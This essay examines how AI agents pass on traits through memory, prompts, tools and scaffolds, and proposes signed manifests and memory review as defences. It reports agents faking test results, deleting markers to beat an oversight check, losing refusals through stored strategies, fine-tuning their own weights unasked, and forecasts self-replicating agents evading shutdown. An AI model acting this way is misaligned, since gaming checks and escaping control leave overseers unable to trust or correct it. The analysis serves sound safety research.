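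Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective criteria instead of human judgment. The software company could count repaired tests by running the full set, including slow tests, on a machine the agent can't reach. An agent would then gain no extra copies by misleading a reviewer. Harris acknowledges that agents could still exploit flaws in an automatic test, and that a high average is no protection if a single bad program can cause a catastrophe.

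The company could also prevent gains from accumulating by starting every round from the founder's weights and using no training data written by later generations. In the example with ten candidates, the expected gain in misleading reviewers would then stay at 1.1 points instead of reaching 22. The gain in coding skill would also stay at 1.1 points, so the company would give up most of the improvement it wanted from successors.

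## Traits inherited through prompts, memory and scaffolding

Training every successor from the founder keeps changes from accumulating in the weights. But agents that run the same model can still have different prompts, notes, tools and scaffolds, and they pass these on to their successors too. Yudkowsky expected prion-like faults, which are inherited outside the blueprint, to matter little in nanomachines. But a coding agent with a memory adds to its notes on every job, so heritable changes can accumulate there.

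### How a chance event becomes heritable

Suppose the approved model, with no advice in its notes, randomly skips a slow test on one job in 20. If an agent skips a test today, its copies are no more likely than other agents' copies to skip one tomorrow, because they all start from the same files.

Suppose every agent finishes a job by writing down what worked, and its copies read these notes before they start. One agent happens to skip a slow test, still passes review, and writes that slow tests can be skipped. Its copies then skip slow tests on nearly every job, so an accident becomes a lasting trait of that lineage.

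The line can spread through the population even if agents that carry it make no more copies than the others. In each round, one in 20 of the agents without the line adds it, and no carrier deletes it. The share without the line after *n* rounds is 0.95ⁿ, so carriers are a majority after 14 rounds and 64 percent of agents after 20. In the Price equation, this growth comes entirely from the transmission term, because copies differ from their parents, always in the same direction. If carriers also made more copies, the line would spread faster.

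Agents also record their experiences selectively. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes agents that store the interactions that earned good feedback and later retrieve those that most resemble the current task. If reviewers reward the wrong behaviour, the agent will store it as a success.

### Prompts and persona files

OpenClaw, a free program for running AI agents, stores much of what makes an agent distinctive in ordinary text files. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that the agent starts every session by reading a file named SOUL.md, which describes its personality, values and way of communicating. The agents also install tools, fix bugs and document what they learn. A sentence that an agent adds to SOUL.md affects all its later sessions and every copy that receives the file.

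The software company's agent has less freedom, because the company writes the standing prompt. But the parent adds a paragraph for each copy, and a copy that starts further copies may forward that paragraph along with its own. If one parent writes "finish before the morning review" for a single urgent job, agents ten generations later may still be hurrying to meet a deadline that has passed.

Comparing weight hashes does not reveal traits that a copy inherits through prompts, memory or scaffolding. Hashing the standing prompt would reveal an edit to that file, but not a paragraph that the parent has added outside it.

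### Memory that erodes refusals

Several experiments have measured how an agent's own memory affects its behaviour. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses "misevolution" for cases where an agent's efforts to improve itself have harmful results. One of the paper's experiments used SE-Agent, a coding agent that summarises its past work as strategies and reads them before new tasks. The agent ran on a 480-billion-parameter model and spent three rounds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. Nobody retrained the model or showed it harmful examples.

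The researchers then asked the agent to write harmful code. It refused 99.4 percent of the requests without the strategies and 54.4 percent with them, while the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. The researchers compared an agent with no memory to one with coding advice in its prompt, so some of the drop in refusals may come from having any such text in the prompt, whatever it recommends. Either way, a copy that received the strategies would probably refuse less often too.

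In a simulated customer-service job, a single event was enough to change an agent's behaviour. The agent handled 100 rounds of requests and kept a record of its actions and ratings, and the researchers tested it on ten queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much worse. The researchers found in the logs that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings. This is only one run with few test queries, but it follows the same steps as the example of the slow tests, in which an unusual action was rewarded, recorded and then became a habit.

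Stronger models also followed bad records. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 case histories from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, in which a simple approach had earned good feedback. They gave these to seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as memory. On average, the models put the previously rewarded approach ahead of the interests of users or the business in 71.8 percent of cases. None of them did so without the memory. In one medical case, the agent offered a user who had been shot only reassurance and deep breathing. Because the researchers wrote the histories, the experiment measures how readily models follow a bad record, not how often they would produce one.

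### Tools and skills

Agents can also write tools, which are programs they call, and skills, which are instructions for a type of task. A copy that inherits a tool doesn't have to solve the same problem again, but it also inherits the tool's bugs.

Shao and colleagues tested this with 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent first had to unpack an archive and could write a tool to do it. It then had to unpack a second archive, which might contain a file path crafted to reach the system's password file. Across eight models, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5 percent of the second tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, at 56 percent, and GPT-4o the highest, at 76 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged which behaviour was unsafe, which is a reason for some caution about its low rate.

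Only some of this unsafe behaviour is heritable. In 34.5 percent of the second tasks, the stored tool itself was unsafe, and any copy that received it would inherit the flaw. In another 31 percent, the tool was sound but the agent used it without the necessary checks. A copy would not inherit that carelessness through the tool, though it might be just as careless because it runs the same model.

A tool can become dangerous without changing when an agent reuses it for a different task. One agent wrote a program to remove names, phone numbers and similar details from customer records, and later used it on medical records. The program left in ages and postal codes, which could help someone identify the patients. Comparing hashes of the program would not have revealed the problem, because the program was the same both times.

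Agents also adopt tools written by strangers. One study inserted malicious code into eight popular projects from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to make 371 samples, and then asked agents to turn these projects into tools. The most cautious of the six models refused only 7.3 percent of the time. If an agent passes its whole tool library to its copies, a single malicious tool can reach every descendant.

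### When the scaffold changes

The scaffold determines how often the model runs, what text it receives and which of its answers are used. Shao and colleagues used a program called AFlow to search for a better scaffold. AFlow started with one that had the model produce a single answer, then tried changes over 20 rounds, judging them by how well the system solved coding problems. The best scaffold had the model produce three answers and then selected one.

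This harmless-looking change cut the refusal rate for harmful coding requests from 36.3 to 5.6 percent and raised the rate of successful attacks from 54.4 to 83.1 percent. Arithmetic may explain most of the drop in refusals. If each attempt independently has a 36.3 percent chance of being a refusal, and the scaffold uses an answer whenever it gets one, the system refuses only if all three attempts do, which has a 0.363³, or 4.8 percent, chance of happening. Attempts at the same request aren't independent, but the researchers did find that the picking step sometimes chose a more detailed answer over a safer one.

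AFlow selected designs for their coding scores, not for compliance with harmful requests, but the winning design came with a loss of refusals. Similarly, a harmful gene can spread because it sits next to a useful one.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The clearest demonstration that agents can evolve while their weights stay fixed is a system named after two ideas. A Gödel machine is a hypothetical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impractical for real software, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests and a growing population of agents. Each agent was a folder of Python code that called an existing language model. One round worked like this:

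1. The researchers' program picked a parent from an archive of all working agents so far. It favoured agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent had some chance.
2. The parent studied the logs of its own test results and proposed a new feature.
3. The parent wrote this feature into its code, which produced a new agent.
4. The new agent attempted ten programming tasks, and more if it did well.
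5. If the new agent ran and could still edit code, it joined the archive. Otherwise the program discarded it.

The founder had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the SWE-bench Verified problems in the test, up from the founder's 20 percent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Successful changes included replacing an exact piece of text instead of a whole file, and making several attempts at a task, then having a model choose the best one.

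All three conditions for evolution were present: the agents' code varied, each new agent started from its parent's code, and higher-scoring agents had more chances to reproduce. A hash of the model's weights would have been the same for the founder and the last agent in the archive.

Two comparison runs help explain the gains. In one, the founding agent made all the changes, so no agent could benefit from an ancestor's better tools when writing the next version, and progress soon tapered off. In the other, the program kept no archive and always modified the latest working agent, so one poor change held back all later versions. The best agent in the main SWE-bench run had two ancestors that scored worse than their parents. A company that signed only improvements would have rejected both and might never have reached the same design.

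The search also favored agents that were lucky or closely fitted to the test. The best agent scored 38 percent on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, over seven points more than on the full set. But much of the improvement was general. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, whose tasks it had never seen, which was twice the original agent's score.

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) report in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* that another agent raised its score on a sample of SWE-bench Verified problems from 17 to 53 percent by editing its own code.

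The Darwin Gödel Machine resembles breeding more than natural selection, because its agents wrote their changes deliberately and a program outside their control chose the parents. Later work gives agents more control over how they improve. *HyperAgents* (2026) argues that fixed improvement procedures limit how fast such systems can progress, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits the HyperAgents project with making the procedure for modifying agents editable as well.

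### Faked tests and deleted markers

Some agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine reported tests that they had never run. When an agent's prompt became very long, its model sometimes wrote an imitation of a tool command and its output instead of using the tool. In *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI, one of the groups that built the system, describes a fake log in which every test passed. The log became part of the agent's context, and the agent later treated its code as tested. If the agent had saved that log for its copies, they would have started with the same false belief.

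Zhang and colleagues then used the system to look for agents that imitated tool calls less often. They put markers in the log whenever an agent really used a tool. If the markers also appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model was imitating a tool call, and the agent lost points. The researchers hid the scoring code from the agents and told them not to change the markers.

One agent earned a perfect score of 2.0 after only two changes in its lineage. It had removed the markers that the scoring code detected from the log, without fixing the underlying problem. The best agent that improved without cheating scored 1.67. A program that favours high scorers would therefore have favoured the agent that cheated, if both had the same number of offspring. Agents cheated more often when they could see the scoring code.

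The researchers caught the deletion because the archive recorded every change to the code. They found no evidence of malicious behaviour, and the agents ran in isolated environments with strict time limits. But although the experiment scored each agent on only three programming tasks, within two steps it produced a heritable change that disabled a safety measurement.

### Switching or replacing the model

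An agent's settings usually name the model it runs on, and a parent can name a different one for its copies, such as a cheaper model or one that refuses fewer requests. The launcher's hash check would detect the switch if the model runs on the company's own servers, but not if the agent rents it from a provider.

A lineage can keep an advantage that evolved in its scaffold code even when its model is replaced. Zhang and colleagues ran the founder and the best agent from the SWE-bench run on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the search had not used. The founder solved 19 percent of the tasks and its descendant solved 59.5 percent. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the founder solved 23 percent and the descendant 33 percent.

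An agent may also change its successors' weights without anyone asking it to. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) describes tests in which one open-weight model ran both a coding agent and an application the agent maintained. The application translated plain English into "kelp", a query language Irregular had invented. At first it got none of the test queries right.

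Irregular told an agent that users were receiving incorrect results and asked it to fix the system, without mentioning training. The agent traced the problem to the model, fine-tuned it and deployed the new version. Later instances of the agent loaded the same file, so the agent had also replaced its successors' weights.

Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning if they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely if the application had an obvious fix. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, though they were less reliable at completing the update. In further tests, one update caused the model to absorb sensitive information, which it could repeat without the original source. Another removed a refusal the model had learned. Both changes affected every service and agent that used the shared model.

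The launcher's hash check could catch this replacement, but Irregular had given the agent access to the system that deploys models, and that access might also let an agent change the expected hash. All later instances in Irregular's tests received the same new weights, so the tests are evidence of inheritance but not of competition between variants.

### Text that other agents find

Agents also read text that didn't come from a parent. Suppose the coding agent adds a comment to the program it is repairing: "This test is slow and safe to skip." Every agent that later works on that file will see the comment, including agents from other lineages that start with empty notes. Bacteria similarly pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from unrelated bacteria, which biologists call horizontal transfer.

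Horizontal transfer, in which agents pick up traits from agents other than their parents, can spread a trait much faster than reproduction. If one agent in a hundred skips slow tests and leaves a comment about it, and 60 percent of the others copy the habit after reading the comment, the share rises from 1 to about 60 percent in a single round. If the habit spread only through reproduction, with carriers leaving three copies for every two left by other agents, reaching that share would take 13 rounds. A record of descent wouldn't reveal the source of the copied habit, because it lists only parents and the comment came from an unrelated agent.

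People have already spread text of this kind between AI systems. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) examined hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts on Reddit and other sites. From early April 2025, many users announced that their chatbot, usually ChatGPT running GPT-4o, had "awakened". The chatbots' personas talked about spirals, recursion and their own consciousness, often in mystical language.

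Many of these users then posted "seeds", which are prompts designed to produce a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Others made "spores", which are files that describe a particular persona so that it can return later. Some personas moved to other companies' models, often at the chatbot's suggestion. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half worked. According to CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, in about 30 percent of cases the relationship led to a project such as spreading seeds or spores. Many of the users' manifestos were explicitly meant to influence the training data of future models.

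Lopez compares the personas to parasites because many of them reinforced their users' false beliefs. A commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* suggested that the users might instead be misguided altruists who wanted to help what they believed were fellow sentient beings. Users copy the text in either case, but their motive affects which texts they copy. Altruists might prefer a seed that pleads for help over one that promises hidden knowledge.

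### Agents that fit in 50 kilobytes

The spiral personas spread only when people copied them. In March 2026, a writer called eggsyntax argued on LessWrong, a forum where researchers discuss AI risks, that agents could soon spread persona files themselves. The post, *Personality Self-Replicators*, uses OpenClaw as its main example. About 50 kilobytes of text distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another, and anyone can download the rest. To reproduce, an agent needs to rent a server, install OpenClaw, copy its files across and start the program.

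Over a slow home connection of ten megabits per second, uploading 50 kilobytes takes 0.04 seconds, while uploading the software company's 140-gigabyte model would take about 31 hours. Most such agents wouldn't have a copy of the model anyway. In the discussion of *Personality Self-Replicators*, eggsyntax expects early ones to send their requests to leading commercial models, as any customer might.

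A self-copying agent mutates whenever it adds something to its personality files or its history. It can still function after many such edits because language models tolerate errors in their prompts. Two agents could also merge their files, creating new combinations of traits for selection to act on. If many agents spread, those with files that helped them find money and servers would leave more copies. The agents could also improve their own files on purpose, so they would not depend on lucky mutations.

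The post presents this as a forecast and describes no agent that has spread this way without human control. It describes the threat as closer to computer viruses than to a model that steals its own weights. Model providers could refuse to serve such agents, hosting companies could shut down their servers, and payment companies could cut off their money. But an agent can switch providers, and one that uses an open-weight model on a server nobody supervises would be harder to stop.

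It is less certain whether a personality survives a change of model. *Persona self replication experiment*, published on LessWrong in April 2026, notes that users who tried to move their GPT-4o personas to other models usually didn't get a faithful copy. Although the seeds are still online, OpenAI stopped most of the spread by training its models against these personas, sending suspicious conversations to a different model, and finally removing GPT-4o, the model that responded best to the seeds, from the chat interface.

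In the experiment, researchers took the prompt for an "awakened" persona from Reddit and trained GPT-4o until it played that persona consistently. This model then described what a successor should preserve and, with help from Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced 50 sample conversations. The researchers used these conversations to fine-tune an ordinary copy of GPT-4o and the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B.

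To test the result, each model rated seven possible identities from −2 to 2 without being given the persona's prompt. Ordinary GPT-4o rated the awakened identity 1.08 points below the average of the other six, while the persona's offspring rated it 1.38 points above. Llama's preference for it rose only from 0.25 to 0.42 points, so most of the persona had not carried over into its weights.

In a second test, the original persona was shown pairs of answers and asked to pick its own. When both models had the persona's prompt, it chose correctly 58 percent of the time against its GPT-4o offspring and 52 percent against Llama, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With only 50 questions, the 58 percent result is compatible with a true rate from about 44 to 72 percent. When the other answer came from ordinary GPT-4o with the same prompt, the persona picked that answer as its own 78 percent of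 the time.

The experiment therefore suggests that a prompt carries much of a persona to a new model, and that fine-tuning can make the persona persist without the prompt, at least on the persona's original model. Gorbachev points out in *Compound Agents Agenda* that it is far from clear what the "self" of such an agent is, but evolution doesn't depend on the answer. If a new model reads "look for free servers" in its inherited files and starts looking for them, that trait has survived, even if the rest of the personality has changed.

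### Spread and selection

A trait can spread without being favoured by selection. Demonstrating selection requires showing that agents or texts with different inherited traits left different numbers of copies because of those traits. By this standard, the evidence for selection on traits inherited outside the model's weights is uneven.

| Case | What later agents or sessions received | What decided how many copies each variant left |
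|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The parent's code with one new feature | The researchers' program, mainly by test scores |
| AFlow | An altered scaffold | The search program, by coding scores |
| Memory experiments | Strategies, or records of past actions and ratings | Nothing, because no agents reproduced |
| Irregular's tests | Fine-tuned weights | Nothing, because all later instances shared one file |
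| Spiral personas | Seeds and spores | Users' choices, which nobody has measured |
| Personality self-replicators | Personality files | No observed cases |

Only the first two cases demonstrate selection, and in both, people designed the contest. The spiral personas are the best evidence of spread outside a laboratory, but selection isn't needed to explain what they had in common. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* reports that GPT-4o produced such personas spontaneously, which other models almost never did. Many personas may therefore have resembled each other because the same model generated them, not because they descended from a successful seed. Lopez considers a ChatGPT update on 27 March the most likely cause of the sudden increase in April 2025.

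*Persona Parasitology* notes that discussion of these personas has been mostly descriptive and examines what the comparison with parasites predicts. If selection was occurring, seeds that users copied more often should have become more common, and later versions should be better at prompting users to copy them. Many of the posts are public and dated, so researchers could trace which seeds came from which and test both predictions.

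## Extending the checks to the whole agent

The software company's launcher already checks the weights, the scaffold and the standing prompt before it starts a copy. The coding agent can still pass traits on through its tools, permissions and notes. A signed manifest can list those parts too, and this works well for anything that can stay the same between releases. Notes are harder to check this way because they are useful only if they change.

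### A manifest for the coding agent

The manifest needs an entry for each part that affects how a new copy behaves.

| Part | What the manifest records | Can it stay fixed between releases? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The hash of each weight file | Yes |
| Standing prompt | The hash of the text | Yes |
| Tools and skills | The hash of each program, its instructions and the description that the model reads | Yes, if new ones wait for the next release |
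| Scaffold | The version and hash | Yes |
| Permissions | The folders, commands and network addresses that the agent may use | Yes, though a copy may receive fewer |
| Starting memory | The hash of the notes that a new copy receives | Only if copies don't inherit new notes |
| Instructions for one job | Rules for what the parent may write | No |

Suppose the first six entries have the toy hashes 4, 11, 8, 20, 3 and 6. The toy hash of this list is 16. If the agent adds one line to its notes and the last hash becomes 7, the hash of the list changes to 22, which invalidates the signature on the whole manifest. If the release team had to sign the manifest again after every job, it would soon approve changes without reading them. It is better to sign the five fixed parts together and treat memory separately.

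Keeping these parts fixed is also good engineering practice. *AgentStripes* (2026), a set of criteria for judging an agent's maturity, calls for developers to pin the versions of models, prompts and third-party tools so that the agent's behaviour doesn't change without their knowledge. Pinning is weaker for a tool that runs on another company's server. The launcher can hash the tool description that the model reads, but the server's owner can change the tool's program without changing that description.

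A list of permissions works only if other software enforces it. *AgenticOS* (2026) proposes an operating system for agents in which the manifest, a signed list of permissions, is the only source of an agent's abilities. If the manifest doesn't declare a tool or a network address, the system creates no interface for using it. A copy that edited its own list would gain no abilities, because the operating system reads the signed one.

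The launcher should also do the copying, rather than the parent. *Dalek* (2026) bases a design for self-reproducing agents on a model that John von Neumann presented in 1948. In that model, a constructor builds the offspring from a description, and a separate copier duplicates the description without interpreting it. The launcher can copy the standing prompt the same way, byte by byte. A parent that retyped or summarised the prompt would have to interpret it, and could accidentally drop a rule.

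### Instructions written for one job

The paragraph that a parent writes for each copy can't have an approved hash, because nobody knows its wording in advance. But a program can check where the paragraph's contents came from. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested such a system in *Signed but Not Safe*, using made-up office tasks such as approving payments. A coordinating agent read a request with two mandatory requirements and passed them to two workers and a final agent, which made the decision.

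In the signed version, the coordinator quoted each requirement word for word and added a rule that a program could test, such as an upper limit on a total. Ordinary code discarded any quotation that wasn't in the request, signed the list, and later tested the final decision against every rule. If the decision broke a rule, the final agent had one chance to correct it before the system refused to act.

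Signing the list of requirements prevented violations when someone altered a requirement on its way to the other agents. With the small model Qwen3-8B, 79.2 percent of runs with an unsigned list ended in a decision that broke a requirement, because the code tested the decision against the altered rule. None of the runs with a signed list did. In almost all of the signed runs, the system refused to act, which made the change visible.

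Signing did not correct mistakes that the coordinator made before the code signed its list. Even with no attacker, 14.6 percent of runs with signed lists ended in a violation, compared with none when the researchers supplied a perfect list. They then added one misleading line before the signing step. The violation rate rose to 37.5 percent with Qwen3-8B, 63.9 percent with gpt-oss-20b and 97.2 percent with gemma-4-12b. All of these violations came from lists that were already wrong when the code signed them.

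Stricter checks before signing blocked all of these violations but also refused 11 to 46 percent of harmless requests, depending on the model. These results are a best case because Chen and colleagues derived the checks' word lists from the same fixed wording that the attacks used.

The software company could require every instruction in the parent's paragraph to quote the company's original request. "Repair the payment module" would pass, while "slow tests can be skipped" would not, because nobody at the company wrote it. The rule would also block useful advice, such as which modules break easily. That advice belongs in memory, where the company can decide separately how much the copies may inherit.

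### Signed skills and agent inventories

Publishers have begun to sign skills, the instructions and scripts that teach an agent a type of task. NVIDIA calls its skill signatures a public experiment and uses the same format as for its models. Each signature covers every file in the skill's folder. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* recommends a strict check, which fails if the folder contains a file added after signing. But the sample commands in the company's announcement include an option that ignores unsigned extra files. A launcher that used those commands would accept a skill folder to which the coding agent had added a file.

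NVIDIA also warns that a signature doesn't prove that a skill is safe, so most of the checking happens before signing. The company's review includes checking whether the skill's description matches what its programs do, whether it needs all the permissions it requests, and whether tests show that it improves the agent's output. Such a review can miss problems. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) points out that automated analysis of a skill's code can be wrong, and that a test run exercises only some of the paths through the code.

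An agent that writes skills must not be able to approve them. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) gives every skill one of four levels: unverified, declared, tested or formal. The operator sets the level before the agent starts, and the running software never raises it. A skill that the coding agent wrote during a job would stay unverified until someone outside the agent had examined it.

A skill that works well with one model may mislead another. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (2026) therefore proposes a credential that ties the skill's hash to the versions of the model and the scaffold used in testing. The test tasks depend on a random value that becomes public only after the skill is registered, so an agent can't tune the skill to them. It could still submit many skills in the hope that one passes by chance. If a useless skill has a one in 20 chance of passing, there is a 64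 percent chance that at least one of 20 useless skills will pass.

Credentials can also limit copying itself. In *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for communication between agents, each signed credential for a skill or tool names the one agent that may use it. If every copy has its own identity, a copy can't use its parent's credentials and must obtain new ones. The issuer could then refuse unapproved copies.

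Most proposals that also cover prompts use a bill of materials, an inventory of a product's parts. In *AgentRiskBOM*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) describe one that includes prompt hashes, tool descriptions, permissions, memory and the points at which a human must approve an action. They wrote inventories for 13 open-source agents and made 33 changes to them, such as adding a tool, switching off logging or removing an approval step. Their software identified the type of change correctly every time. But they edited the inventories directly, so the test doesn't show that the software would notice an agent that changed its prompt but not its inventory. To detect that, the launcher has to compute the hashes itself.

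Industry standards are less complete. OWASP's *Agent Observability Standard*, from a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, lists an agent's models, tools, knowledge sources and memory, but has no entry for prompts and no field for hashes. It also requires a new inventory whenever one of the listed parts changes, which helps investigators trace changes but doesn't prevent them. OWASP CycloneDX is a widely used format for software inventories. A version announced for the fall of 2026 can record what an agent may do, which tools it may call and where it needs human approval. A launcher could compare a new copy with such a record and refuse to start the copy if they differ.

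### Four ways to handle memory

The company can choose how much of an agent's memory its copies inherit.

| Design | What copies can still inherit through memory | Work it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notes passed on | Nothing | Every copy learns everything again | Agents leave notes in places that nobody wipes |
| Reset to a signed snapshot | The same approved notes for all copies | One review per snapshot, and the loss of later lessons | A bad line in the snapshot reaches every copy |
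| Reviewed and signed additions | Any difference that reviewers approve | Reading every addition | Reviewers miss a harmful line, which then spreads with a valid signature |
| Free writing with a tamper-evident log | Anything | Little at first, then investigation and repair | A harmful line spreads before anyone reads the log |

Passing on no notes removes the most variation, but it also discards the most experience. In Anthropic's tests with household devices, inherited notes raised a small model's success rate from 45 percent to as much as 84 percent. An agent that retries until it succeeds needs an average of 2.2 attempts at 45 percent and 1.2 at 84 percent, so wiping the notes could nearly double the number of attempts. The coding agent could also get around the wipe by leaving advice as comments in the program it repairs, so the company would have to treat that program as memory too.

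A signed snapshot keeps some of this experience. Suppose the company approves a new set of 200 notes once a week. At one minute per note, the review takes three hours and 20 minutes, however many copies use the notes. The launcher can check the snapshot with a hash, as it does the weights. Differences that arise during the week disappear when the copies shut down, unless the company puts them into the next snapshot. If the company always takes notes from the highest-scoring agent, it will select for whatever produces high scores, including notes on how to mislead reviewers.

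Reviewing each addition keeps memory more up to date but takes far more work. If a thousand agents each write five notes a day, reading all 5,000 at one minute each takes 83 hours. The company would need software to merge duplicates and probably a model to do most of the reading.

This review also has to be very accurate if nobody repeats it. Suppose that no agent in a large population starts with the line about slow tests, that one in 20 of the agents without it adds it each round, and that agents with the line leave three copies for every two that other agents leave. Agents with the line become the majority after five rounds. If reviewers reject nine out of ten of these additions but never recheck an approved note, this takes 11 rounds. The review only about doubles the time because agents whose additions get through still leave copies at the same higher rate.

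Reviewing old notes again is much more effective. While carriers are rare, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of about 1.5 per round. If a repeated review removes the line from more than a third of carriers in each round, this factor falls below 1 and the line stays rare. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) proposes a format for signed memory entries with an expiry date, which would remove old notes automatically. The company could renew a note only after a new review. But a reviewer who misjudged a line once will probably misjudge it again, so a different person or model should do the second review.

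Letting agents write notes freely takes the least work at first. A tamper-evident log still allows this, but it exposes later attempts to rewrite the history. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes a system that records which agent created each note and every later change to it, so an investigator can isolate all the notes from one agent. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) describes software that traces a bad entry forward to the decisions, stored notes and other agents it may have affected.

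If the line about slow tests has shaped the training examples for a successor, deleting the line from memory won't remove the habit from the successor's weights. Even a perfect log can only help the company identify which successors to withdraw.

A mixture of these designs suits the coding agent best. Each copy can write notes freely during its own job, as long as they are logged, and the launcher can start the next copy from a signed snapshot. Reviewers then read the logged notes and add the useful lessons to the next snapshot. Agents lose up to a week of experience, but a note becomes heritable only after a reviewer approves it.

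### What a signed memory entry proves

In *SMSR* (2026), a trusted server adds a cryptographic tag to every note that arrives through the proper channel. When an agent searches its memory, the system ignores any note without a valid tag. Nobody can get a note accepted by editing the file directly, because only the server has the key needed to make a valid tag.

The coding agent doesn't need to break in, though, because it can write "slow tests can be skipped" through the proper channel, like all its notes, and the server tags the line. The tag proves that the note came through that channel and that nobody has changed it since. The server never runs the slow tests, so it can't check whether the advice is good. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) explains that a signature shows that an authorised component wrote an entry, not that the entry is true.

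Records of where a note came from only partly help. *MutMem* (2026) describes another system, MemLineage, which tracks which entries each note derives from, so that a note based on an untrusted source can't justify a sensitive action. *Ground Truth First* (2026) cites a proof that defences based on content or descent can fail after an agent has summarised the material in its own words. Even reliable records wouldn't flag the line about slow tests, because the agent learned it from its own success and not from an untrusted source.

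Some notes contain claims that a program can check. Rahman and Kim keep a second log of the safety steps an agent has carried out, and only trusted code outside the model can write to it. If a note marks a step as complete, the agent may skip that step only if the log also records it as complete. In their tests, this blocked every false claim and always let agents skip steps they had completed.

The software company could use such a log to catch an "all tests passed" note when some tests never ran. The log can't show whether skipping slow tests is wise, because that is advice rather than a claim about an event, so the company has to rely on judgment. In *MutMem-V2* (2026), the system keeps suspicious notes with signed evidence of why it flagged them, without judging whether they are true.

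A set of notes can also mislead even when each note is accurate. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes memories that gradually fill with unrepresentative experience until the agent's behaviour drifts, although no single entry is malicious. Suppose the coding agent records 50 times when skipping a slow test did no harm, but never learns of the two times when skipping it let through a bug that a customer later found. A reviewer could confirm all 50 notes and still approve a memory that wrongly suggests skipping the test is safe. The reviewer therefore has to compare the whole snapshot with outside information, such as customers' bug reports.

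### Self-copying projects with fixed rules

A few projects already let agents reproduce while some rules stay the same. Conway Research's *Automaton* is an open-source program for agents that have to earn what their computing costs. A successful agent can start a new machine, fund its child's digital wallet, write the child's first prompt and leave it to run.

Every child receives a constitution of three laws that agents can't modify. The first law forbids harm and overrides the other two. The second requires the agent to earn its existence through honest work. The third forbids deception but allows the agent to guard its strategy against strangers.

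The project locks only one short text, so nearly everything else about an agent can vary. An agent can edit its own source code, install tools, write skills and rewrite the file that describes its identity. If it runs low on money, it switches to a cheaper model, so even the weights can differ between parent and child. Conway Research says that selection pressure determines which lineages survive. The project is therefore designed to meet all three conditions for evolution.

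A hash of the constitution would match in every child, but it checks only the text, not how each agent applies it. Suppose one agent records in its notes that misleading advertisements count as honest work, and earns twice as much money as a result. Its lineage can afford more children, all with an intact copy of the law against deception. COAI Research, an AI alignment research group, objects that a constitution is not alignment.

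As further safeguards, the project logs every change, limits how quickly an agent can modify itself and lets the agent's creator audit everything. But Conway Research describes no outside verifier that refuses to start a child with altered laws. The company's cloud service could act as the verifier, because it rents out the machines that children run on. Without one, the protection may depend on software that the agent can edit.

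*Replication* (2026), a design document for agents called Golems, puts some limits outside the agent. The design deliberately mutates the rules of thumb that child agents follow, so it creates more variation than Automaton needs to. But each child has a maximum lifespan, and smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, enforce the safety controls. A child couldn't escape those controls by editing its own files, as long as everything it needs to keep running depends on the contracts.

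Unlike both designs, the software company's manifest locks the model, prompt, tools, scaffold and permissions, and leaves only the notes open to change. Automaton's approach makes sense for studying what agents will become, but it is a poor way to keep them unchanged.

### The costs of identical copies

Locking most of an agent also stops it from improving. A company that had locked the founder's scaffold in the Darwin Gödel Machine would have missed a descendant that solved more than twice as many problems with the same model. The company could recover much of this loss by letting a few agents experiment on isolated machines and then testing their best ideas for the next release. Improvement would be slower because every new idea would need approval first.

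Identical copies also share every flaw. Suppose each version of an agent has a 1 percent chance of containing a hidden fault. If the company runs 100 copies of one version, there is a 1 percent chance that all 100 have the fault. If it runs 100 independently developed versions, the average number of faulty agents is still one, but the chance that all are faulty is practically zero.

Variety isn't always safer, however. With 100 independent versions, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one is faulty, compared with 1 percent for identical copies. Identical copies are therefore better if a single faulty agent could cause a catastrophe, while variety is better if the company can survive some failures but not every agent failing at once.

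Reviewing is a case of the second kind. If three reviewers each miss a bad note 10 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. But three copies of the same model with the same prompt may all miss the same notes, in which case the second and third reviews add almost nothing.

Using different models helps less than this arithmetic suggests, because they often share weaknesses. The misleading line in the experiment by Chen and colleagues increased violations in all three models, which came from different companies. Three models with those failure rates would all fail on 23 percent of requests if they failed independently, and on 37.5 percent, the same rate as the best model alone, if their failures overlapped as much as possible. Each of the eight models that Shao and colleagues tested with reused tools behaved unsafely in more than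 half of the tasks.

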